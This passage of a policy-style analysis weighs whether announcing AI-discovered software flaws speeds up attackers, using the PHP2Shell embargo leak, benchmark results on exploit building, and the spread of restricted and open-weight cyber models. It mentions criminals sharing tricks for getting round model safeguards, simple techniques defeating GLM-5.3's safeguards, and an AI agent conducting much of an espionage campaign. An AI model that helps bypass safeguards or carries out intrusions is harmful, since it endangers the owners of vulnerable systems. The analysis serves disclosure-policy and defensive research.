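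These scores come from 2025 models, and later ones need less help. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 920 known flaws without giving them any description. The agents had to find, trigger and repair a flaw. They crashed the program in 40 to 68 per cent of the tasks, but found and fixed the intended flaw in only 16 to 26 per cent. Opus 4.6 with no spending limit had the highest success rate. When the agents received an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash record, they repaired 83 to 87 per cent of the flaws, so finding the flaw was much harder than fixing it.

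The newer models thus did about as well without a description as the best model in the CyberGym study did with one. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different flaws, budgets and scoring. If it holds, a description is worth roughly half a year of progress in AI models. An attacker interested in one particular flaw usually can't wait that long, because the vendor will probably have issued a patch by then.

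GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 66 per cent of the tasks but the intended one in only 22 per cent, so about two-thirds of its successes involved other flaws. A searcher who will accept any flaw in a program evidently needs a hint much less than one who wants a specific flaw. The benchmark somewhat exaggerates this difference because it uses old versions of programs, which may contain several flaws that the maintainers have since fixed.

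### What a patch adds

A patch reveals where a flaw is and much of the detail about it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models the changed lines from 18 Firefox security patches, along with the component's name and Mozilla's severity rating. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8, a public model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards switched off, triggered 11 but exploited only 2. The exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself, an easier target than the full browser.

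The researchers found a similar pattern with 21 flaws in Windows, although the models worked without the source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws and gained full control of the machine with 8, at an average cost of about $2,000 per successful exploit. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 but completed no exploits.

Anthropic didn't run the same test without the patches, so nobody can say how many of these flaws the models would have found anyway. But the two models were fairly close in their ability to trigger flaws, and differed widely in their ability to exploit them. Having the patch seems to remove most of the work of finding a flaw, while building the exploit still depends on the model's ability.

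### The most valuable piece of information

The tests suggest that the most valuable thing an announcement can reveal to an attacker who wants one particular unpatched flaw is its exact location. When told which function to examine, models that cost a few cents to run found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and their false alarms no longer mattered. Naming even the file helps far less, and Project Zero's early notices name only the product. The type of mistake is the second most valuable detail, since an attacker can try each possible type.

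A single flaw is of little use to a rival developer, who gains more from the method used to find it, especially the part that rejects false reports. Cheap models could already detect the FreeBSD flaw, but clearbluejar needed an extra checking stage to make the list short enough for one person to read. The published descriptions of Anthropic's scaffold and the free code from the AI Cyber Challenge are therefore probably more useful to rivals than the location of any flaw in FreeBSD or OpenBSD.

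None of these experiments measures the value of the existence proof. Every prompt told the model to look for flaws, so the search began regardless of whether it was expected to succeed. People deciding whether to pay for a search need to believe that it will succeed, but no one has run a controlled test on them.

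## Rediscovery when little more than a flaw's existence is known

In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP got out before the patch, accidentally creating the closest thing to a test of whether knowing that a flaw exists helps others find it. About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, and the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider take control of a web server without a password. For several hours, the public knew little more than that the flaws existed. One company had privately received a similar hint four days earlier, and its chief executive says the company found the same problem that night.

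### Ten weeks of secrecy

The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, gives the fullest history in its statement *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024, one of those developers saw the first signs of a flaw in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit the flaw but couldn't see how. Every fix it considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

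AI-assisted audits made the problem urgent. Earlier in 2026 the Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but it says later reports made the full danger clear. On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server through the memory problem, and OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day. The security company Wiz reported another way to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September.

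The PHP Foundation calls OpenAI's report independent. The people involved may have worked independently, but Calif was working within OpenAI's programme, and Sabin (2026) writes in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that researchers found the flaws partly with an OpenAI model. Two groups that examine the same code in the same weeks, perhaps with the same model, are more likely to find the same flaw than two groups picked at random.

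The secret stayed out of public view for ten weeks, from 11 August to 20 October. By the end, close to 100 vendors were observing the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member.

### One night at Chainguard

One of those vendors was Chainguard, which distributes ready-built open-source software. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) relays the account of Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard ran its own tools and a leading AI model on the code, with a basic prompt to find bad vulnerabilities, and found the same issue. On Saturday, it received the full details and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

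This is the earliest documented case of an outsider finding a flaw from little more than the news that it existed. The hint named only the product, as Google's one-week notices do, though a researcher's warning also implied that the flaw was serious. In 2008, the first outsider to find Kaminsky's DNS flaw had a patch to study and took about two days.

Anybody could have typed the prompt at any time, so the hint seems to have affected where Chainguard searched more than how it searched. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. Only some of Chainguard's findings matched, and until Saturday the company had no way of knowing which of its candidates the researcher meant. A vendor preparing a patch needs to know that, but an attacker can use any candidate that works.

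Lorenc's account needs some caution because he published it to defend Chainguard's decision to release the fix early, and his defence relies partly on how easily the company found the flaw and built an exploit. Adermann disputed other parts of the account, but Barnes doesn't report any challenge to that part. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same search would have succeeded a month earlier without the hint. Nor does anyone know how many other companies heard the rumour, searched and found nothing, since a company that failed would have had little reason to post about it.

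### What was public, hour by hour

The table gives times in UTC.

| Time | Event | What an outsider could newly learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers circulate on forums and social media | PHP has two critical flaws, in versions as old as PHP 5, that allow server takeover |
| Later on 20 October | The PHP project confirms the flaws | The correct severity and the time of the patch |
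| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video by mistake | A working attack exists, with some technical details |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds | The fix, in compiled form |
| 21 October, by 13:44 | PHP releases the patches | The fix in source code, followed by technical descriptions |

At least part of the leak was innocent. A Hacker News user posted the CVE numbers to alert others who follow PHP's release cycle. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes the user's apology, which says they hadn't known of any embargo. It adds that other people were leaking too. The post gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10, while PHP's own score was 9.2.

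The PHP project then had to decide how much to confirm. According to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026), its early notice promised patches at 14:00 on 21 October, or sooner if details became public or attacks began. Poireault treats 21 October as the original date, but *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Foundation's statement, reports that the project moved the release up from 22 October. The project didn't publish the patches immediately because distributors were still packaging them, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

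Defenders could act on even this sparse notice. The EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare, and the EU team suggested disconnecting vulnerable systems from the internet if they couldn't be patched immediately. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Sabin mentions 4chan and some Wikipedia services among the sites that went offline until their owners patched them.

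Calif's video showed its attack working against real targets. The company deleted the video, but copies spread. The official patches came about 18 hours after the video, and until then attackers had technical clues while most users had no fix to install.

### The notice, the video and the early fix

The leaked identifiers, the official notice, the video and Chainguard's builds all came out within 17 hours, so their effects are hard to separate. The best evidence comes from decoy servers, which security companies put online to record attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the earliest request resembling an exploit to 21:57 on 20 October, seven hours after the identifiers leaked and two hours after the video came out.

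The PHP Foundation says the video "accelerated development" of attack code, and OffSeq's timing fits, but the evidence is thin. OffSeq runs only a small number of decoys, and somebody who started work when the identifiers leaked might have needed seven hours even without the video. The decoys also couldn't be exploited, so they recorded what people sent but not whether it would have worked.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, and Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports the same date, citing Amazon. Neither the public leak nor the video can have caused these attempts, because both came three days later. An attacker may have found the flaw independently, or an insider may have passed on the details or tested the attack, since Chainguard's hint the day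 before shows that word was already spreading in private. If an attacker found the flaw alone, secrecy was less useful than the vendors believed, but if an insider talked, the embargo had too many members.

Chainguard's early release drew the angriest reaction. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix in compiled form while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Lorenc replied that several vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, called this false and said the vendors had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so probing can't be enough to end an embargo.

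The harm from Chainguard's builds was probably small. They gave attackers a lead of about six hours at most, and the Foundation knew of no working exploit when the official patches came out. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates its earliest related traffic to 08:36 on 21 October, 55 minutes after the builds appeared. But the traffic came from a scanner whose name included "php2shell", and anyone could have written a scanner from what was already public. GreyNoise's count also starts that day, so it provides little evidence about the night before.

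Social media posts claimed that people had used AI to rebuild the attack from the leaked information before the patch, but no firm source supports this. The Foundation examined several supposed exploits that circulated on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Chainguard's search, which relied on a private hint, remains the best evidence that a bare hint was enough to rediscover the flaw.

The release of the official patches had a more visible effect. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly afterward, and OffSeq recorded a new type of attack request at 16:21, less than three hours after the release. The patches came with technical descriptions and worldwide news coverage, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of the three.

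### The attacks that followed

By 28 October GreyNoise had counted 209,276 exploitation attempts and 414 attacking addresses. Only two attempts had succeeded against its deliberately vulnerable test servers, both from the same address on 28 October, a week after the patches. CISA had added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports confirmed exploitation without mass attacks.

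Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries, and had broken into a network linked to the US government. If that is right, skilled attackers had an exploit that worked on real targets within a week of the patches.

The gap between attempts and successes suggests that knowing about the flaw was much easier than exploiting it. Wiz's researchers said demonstrating an attack had required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", while Lorenc said it took Chainguard little effort. Both could be right if a good model handles most of the steps. In that case, the low success rate suggests that few of the people attacking GreyNoise's servers had such a model or knew how to use it.

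They may have plenty of time to improve. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

PHP also had more flaws of this kind. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that became public two days after the PHP2Shell patches and was still unpatched on 19 November, almost four weeks later. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven critical flaws that day, including an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. The news may have led others to look for flaws in PHP, much as Team Atlanta's find led Google to look in SQLite. But several companies were already auditing the language with AI, so some of these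 flaws would probably have been found anyway.

### Older estimates of rediscovery

PHP2Shell is a single famous case, so it can't show how often two people find the same flaw. Two groups of researchers tried to measure this in 2017, and their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year, and that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average.

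In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports in public data on more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Within a year, 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws were found independently by at least two people. For Android, the share reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

Much of the difference comes from whose flaws each study counted. An exploit seller or a spy agency wants flaws that will stay secret, so RAND's collection probably contained more obscure ones. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed any flaw that a second group found and kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted reports to software makers, which produce more duplicates because many come from people hunting for rewards in the same popular programs with similar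 tools. Neither estimate gives the probability that an attacker already has a particular flaw.

At a constant rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw during a ten-week embargo is about 1 per cent, and at 20 per cent a year it is about 4 per cent. But OpenAI reported the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif, and Chainguard found it before the embargo ended. Chainguard had a hint, however, and the case is being discussed only because the secret didn't hold. The case is therefore a reason to doubt that the old rates still apply, but it can't be used to estimate a new rate.

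### Should flaws found by AI count as public?

Open-source developers argued about this in 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list for discussing vulnerabilities. In that debate, Stanley was tempted to give up on embargoes for anything found with a language model. The reasoning is that if one person's model found a flaw, another person's will too, and the embargo then only hides the flaw from people who would have protected themselves.

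People on that side cited duplicate reports as evidence. Others replied that a model's results vary between runs, so one search may find a flaw that the next misses. The tests on the Mythos flaws support this reply, since clearbluejar's first search with Gemma missed a flaw that the same model found in every later scan.

Variation between a model's runs helps keep a flaw secret only while few people are searching, so it is unlikely to keep a flaw in a popular program secret. Suppose a single search of Quillpage has a 5 per cent chance of finding Larkfield's flaw. One other searcher will probably miss it, but if 100 people search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent.

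Duplicate reports are weaker evidence that flaws in general get rediscovered than they look, though, because the easy flaws produce nearly all of them. Suppose Quillpage contains 10 easy flaws, each of which a searcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding, and 90 hard ones with a 1 per cent chance each. If 20 people search and report everything they find, the maintainers can expect about 118 reports describing 26 different flaws. About 15 of those flaws will have only one finder, but the maintainers may well conclude that no flaw stays secret any more, because some 78 per cent of the reports will be repeats.

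A rule that treats every flaw found by AI as public would expose those 15 needlessly. It would also be hard to enforce, because a researcher can decline to mention the model. A time limit avoids both problems. The private mailing list on which Linux distributors share news of unpatched flaws has long capped embargoes at 14 days, regardless of how the reporter found the flaw. That would be too short for some repairs, but it limits how long users' safety depends on nobody else looking for the flaw.

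### What frequent rediscovery would change

The more often people rediscover flaws independently, the less an announcement helps attackers. Suppose Quillpage's maintainers need ten weeks to write a patch. If attackers have a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw unaided in that time, and a 40 per cent chance once Larkfield has named Quillpage, the announcement raises their chance by 38 percentage points. If they have a 70 per cent chance unaided and an 80 per cent chance with the name, it raises their chance by only 10 points.

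Secrecy is also less useful in the second case, because it fails seven times in ten. That doesn't necessarily mean Larkfield should announce the flaw on the first day, since the announcement still adds some risk and helps users only if they can act before the patch arrives. Wikipedia could switch off some services for a few hours in October, but it couldn't have kept them off for ten weeks.

The better response is to write the patch faster. PHP's developers had known of the memory problem since 2024, and much of the delay came from indecision and a shortage of staff. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure", and its security team has begun to allow majority decisions. A stalled repair carried little risk when an outsider would probably have needed years to find the flaw, but if an outsider can find it overnight with a basic prompt, a delay of months is dangerous even without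 an announcement.

Flaws differ too much for one rediscovery rate to determine how long an embargo should last. Some can be found by any public model, while others have so far been found only with a model that one company keeps private. The harder flaws may stay secret until rivals build a comparable model, so announcing them gives away more. Maintainers could roughly check how easy a reported flaw is to find by running several public models on their own code, without a hint, and counting how often the flaw turns up. Vidoc Security's scans cost less than $30 a file. A flaw that appears in most runs needs a patch within days, and even one that never appears should get a deadline, since the next public model may find it.

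## What rival developers and attackers did after the announcements

The clearest case of a rival acting on an announcement is that of AISLE, which also uses AI to search for software flaws and whose founder tried cheap models on the flaws Anthropic showcased. AISLE wrote that Anthropic's FreeBSD announcement on 7 April 2026 made its researchers wonder whether Claude Mythos Preview had missed something. On 13 April, six days later, AISLE's system found three more flaws in FreeBSD. The company reported them the next day, and FreeBSD's developers released fixes on 29 April. The most serious flaw was over 20 years old and would have let anyone on the same local network take control of a machine.

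AISLE already knew how to find software flaws, so Anthropic's announcement changed only where the company searched. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, credits AISLE with 20 of the 23 flaws that OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. The announcement sped up the discovery of the three FreeBSD flaws by however long AISLE would otherwise have taken to examine FreeBSD, which could be weeks or years. Google's Big Sleep team had likewise found its first SQLite flaw after hearing about Team Atlanta's. In both cases, hearing a product named led a capable team to a different flaw in it. An attacker with similar tools could have done the same without telling anyone.

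Fort argues that Anthropic almost certainly hadn't found the three flaws first, because FreeBSD's notices credit only AISLE. But such notices credit whoever reported a flaw, and Anthropic had many findings it hadn't yet reported. There is firmer evidence from OpenSSL that the two companies' searches overlapped. Its release of 7 April credited Anthropic with one flaw, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier, so both were evidently searching the same code before the public had heard of Mythos.

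Forescout, a network security company, says the announcement of Project Glasswing also made it reconsider its plans. It had used AI models to find four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, and had meant to publish them once the maintainers had fixed them. Instead, it published while the maintainers were still working on repairs, and named the product, the affected versions and the type of each flaw. It reasoned that somebody else with an AI system might find the same flaws during a long embargo. That may be right, but publishing early gave attackers information about where to look before users had a fix to install. A full account of the harm from Anthropic's announcement would have to include disclosures prompted by it, like this one, even though Anthropic neither made nor controlled them.

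### Restricted models from OpenAI and Google

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Only customers who had proved they were defenders could use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described the launch as, in effect, a direct response to Project Glasswing.

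OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention Anthropic and presents the launch as preparation for OpenAI's next models. The company had been testing its models' hacking skills since 2023. It had run a private trial of Codex Security, a product that finds and fixes flaws, since about October 2025, and had opened its access programme for defenders in February. It could hardly have trained a special version of a model, tested it and arranged tiers of identity checks within a week. Anthropic's news may have affected the launch date or wording, but it probably didn't prompt the work.

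The timing of GPT-5.5, a stronger general model that OpenAI released later in April, supports the same conclusion. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Developers need months to train such a model, so OpenAI must have been close behind before it could read anything about Mythos. But it had not fully caught up. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability and Mythos Preview about seven, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months for Mythos Preview.

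On 11 May, OpenAI announced Daybreak, a larger programme for finding and fixing flaws with partner companies. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Daybreak resembled Project Glasswing, though OpenAI built it on Codex Security and its existing access programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an update from 22 June, listed Firefox, OpenBSD and FreeBSD among the systems in which its models had helped find flaws. Anthropic had featured all three in April. OpenAI may have chosen them because Anthropic did, but they are also natural choices for demonstrating a flaw-finding tool, and the list included other software, such as Apple's Safari browser.

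Calif found one of the PHP2Shell attacks during an audit that was part of Patch the Planet, Daybreak's open-source project. If Daybreak was partly a reply to Anthropic, then Anthropic's announcement also had an indirect effect on PHP.

A test that OpenAI published in August suggests that a rival needed to copy little. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which carried out 95 per cent of a set of advanced security requests. The general model it was based on, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 1.5 per cent and refused nearly all the rest. But when neither model refused, Sol sometimes did better, scoring higher on an open-ended test of finding flaws and writing them up, and on the standard version of a difficult exploit-building test.

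Much of what GPT-5.6-Cyber added was therefore willingness, which fits Anthropic's statement that it hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically for these skills.

Google announced its own restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on 21 July. It limited early access to governments and trusted partners, and TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that it published neither a price nor its selection criteria. Google DeepMind (2026) says the company drew on its database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects. Google couldn't have collected this material in the three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and it had published Big Sleep's first flaw 17 months before that announcement. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for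 governments and enterprises* describes a successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which the company later offered to selected customers and agencies through the Fairwind Program.

Google and OpenAI may have learned more from how Anthropic released its model than from what the model could do. All three companies now give vetted partners a model, or a version of one, that they withhold from the public. But OpenAI arguably did this first, because since February it had offered a few organisations models that refused fewer security requests.

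| Date in 2026 | What the developer did | Evidence that Mythos influenced it | Work that began earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | AISLE finds three flaws in FreeBSD | The company says so | OpenSSL flaws from 2025 onwards |
| Soon after 7 April | Forescout publishes four unfixed flaws | The company says so | Tests of AI models from 2025 onwards |
| 14 April | OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber | Claimed by the press; OpenAI's post doesn't mention it | Testing since 2023, access programme since February |
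| Later in April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | None, and too soon to be a reaction | Months of training |
| 11 May | OpenAI launches Daybreak | Claimed by the press; similar partner scheme | Codex Security, in trials since about October 2025 |
| 21 July | Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Similar restricted access | Big Sleep since 2024, OSS-Fuzz for over ten years |
| By early September | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | Timing only | Earlier GLM models |

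Companies' statements about their motives are unreliable because they may understate or overstate a competitor's influence. OpenAI had no commercial reason to credit a competitor, whereas AISLE, a much smaller company, gained attention by linking its work to Mythos. The earlier dates are better evidence because they don't depend on such statements. The dates suggest that the announcement redirected work and perhaps hurried some launches, but that the main rivals had started long before it.

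### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model matters more to attackers than another restricted one, because its developer can't monitor private copies or take them back. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, and they were also making progress before April. In Forescout's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5 built a simple exploit without help, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also built a harder one. Forescout had already found the OpenNDS flaws when Project Glasswing led it to reconsider when to publish, so the news about Mythos did not contribute to these models' abilities.

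In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated how far such models trail the best closed ones. The comparison uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines the results of many security tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Open-weight | Cyber ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | No | 157 |
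| GLM-5.3 | By early September | Yes | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to partners only | No | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | No | 171 |

In October, the best open-weight model was thus about as capable as the best closed models had been in March or April. That method counts back from the date of the estimate, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month by 6 October, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Measured from one model's release to the other's, the gap would be more than a month shorter.

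The index measures some skills better than others. Epoch AI built the June version from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model exploits a known flaw. The best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark it found for discovering flaws in source code. Some of the scores come from the developers' own reports. Epoch AI also had to correct for faults in the tests. In one set of 898 flaws, for example, a model could probably gain full control through only 60 to 70 per cent of them, so the researchers treated 65 per cent as a perfect score. Mantell and Stewart add that some models took only a few of the tests. Six to seven months is therefore a rough estimate of the gap in building exploits, and the gap in finding flaws could be quite different.

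AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, using its own tests. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a whole network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer such tests and they lack active defenders. Models released during most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months on AISI's tests, so the gap was narrowing.

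CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, sounded less impressed. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two agencies may be describing the same gap in different ways, since GLM-5.2 was only months behind, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both come out in those months.

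Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap. The company delayed releasing the model's weights to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's researchers tested the model, and on 29 September *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in an exploit-building test, and Mythos Preview in 56.

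On that test the two models are nearly equal, while on Epoch AI's index they are as far apart as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if governments distrust open ones, which is a reason to prefer Epoch AI's more cautious comparison. Either way, Anthropic's partners had only about five months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download a model close to it. That is coincidentally near the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best head start for defenders, though their figure depended on an assumed cost of delay.

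These gaps don't measure how much an announcement sped anyone up, because a follower that arrives six months after the leader might have taken six months anyway. AISI's results hint that the gap had started to narrow without help from the Mythos announcement. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks and came out five months after it, in about April, when the announcement was at most a few weeks old.

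### Attackers already used AI

Criminals don't publicly announce their work, so it is harder to tell what prompted them to use AI, and when. Security companies see some of their attacks and conversations, which show that many attackers had taken up AI well before April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects several such findings. CrowdStrike reported that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89 per cent from 2024 to 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work. One person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, but still directed every stage.

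CSIS concludes that attackers were mostly doing familiar things faster and more cheaply. Microsoft, for instance, saw North Korean hackers use language models to study flaws that were already public. Moderately skilled groups gained the most. They could check and use a model's output but had lacked the staff to work at scale. They closely resemble the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". If the announcements of AI-found flaws sped up any attackers, they probably sped up these groups.

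CSIS notes that attackers now begin scanning for vulnerable machines within minutes of a new CVE appearing, often before defenders have finished reading the notice. They are reacting to the flaw's location and details, and would do so whether a person or an AI system had found it.

Forescout's study of criminal forums shows how interest in the method spread. In 2025 experienced members were mostly sceptical about AI, and the "underground" models on sale did perform poorly. A year later, several forums had sections devoted to AI, and experienced members were coaching beginners. They recommended either commercial models, with tricks for getting round the safeguards, or open-weight models run on a private machine. Claude had been a favourite since the second half of 2025, so the shift in attitude began at least three months before the Mythos announcement. The posts Forescout describes are about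 what members had found useful, which may persuade criminals more than a company's claims do.

Some attackers took an interest in published security tools. Forescout found a forum administrator urging members to learn to use AI for break-ins and discussing PentestGPT, an open-source framework that researchers had made for authorised security testing. HexStrike AI, a free program that lets language models operate existing security tools, attracted attention even faster. The security company Check Point reported in September 2025 that, soon after the program's release, people on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws, though this is not evidence that it worked for them.

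Misuse of the free systems from the AI Cyber Challenge would be harder to trace. Someone who runs one on a private copy of a program leaves nothing for investigators to see, and the flaw it finds looks the same as one found by other means. Even if no misuse were reported, that would be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

For many criminals, a new flaw isn't worth the effort. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in mid-September that zero-day use had not yet increased, and guessed that old, unpatched flaws still earned attackers enough. CSIS cites supporting evidence that 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and many relied on stolen passwords. In the investment model, V is small for these criminals. Convincing them that AI can find flaws raises p, but pV may still be less than the cost of trying.

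### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency found that only the attacks' speed, low cost and persistence were new.

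According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes those that don't. The count ends four days before the PHP2Shell leak, so the rush to attack PHP servers can't explain the rise.

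The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, in a notice covered by Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). By then people were calling the period "Black October", a name that Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, traces to a run of critical flaws that became public that month in PHP, the code-hosting software GitLab and elsewhere.

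Lambert, who studies open models, had been less worried a few weeks earlier. Blanco relays his view that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That was weak reassurance, because when attackers run a model on their own machines, its developer receives no records of its use. CSIS adds that AI-written code and messages don't show the personal habits that investigators use to recognise authors. Investigators may often be able to tell that an attacker used AI without learning which model.

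### What the dates can prove

Attackers became more active after the Mythos announcement, but any of several other changes could have increased attacks even if Anthropic had published nothing. General models had improved, a model close to Mythos Preview had become free to download, and free tools for directing the models had spread. Prices had also fallen. In AISI's tests, a full-length run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

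The evidence favours cheaper access as the main cause of the rise. The British agency dates the rise from September and specifically mentions open models and resold access. GLM-5.3 was available by the start of that month. If the news had prompted attackers to act, and they could do so quickly, the rise should have started in April or May. The announcement could still have had a slower effect, because a group that started building its own system in April might not have been ready before September.

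Some of the rise in recorded AI attacks may also come from people looking more closely after the announcements, rather than from more attacks. An investigator who has read about Mythos is more likely to look for signs of AI in an attack, and a company that has read about it may check its systems and discover an old breach.

Records of flaws have the same problem. Epoch AI counted severe vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. The increase coincides with Mythos Preview, but also with the credits Anthropic gave its partners to search for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same spending.

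Even within a single project, it can be hard to tell why more vulnerabilities are being found. Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability, a minor one, in the file-transfer program curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. According to Fort, the maintainers then confirmed a record 12 more that were awaiting publication. Newer models could explain the increase, but so could better scaffolds around old models or more people searching because of the publicity.

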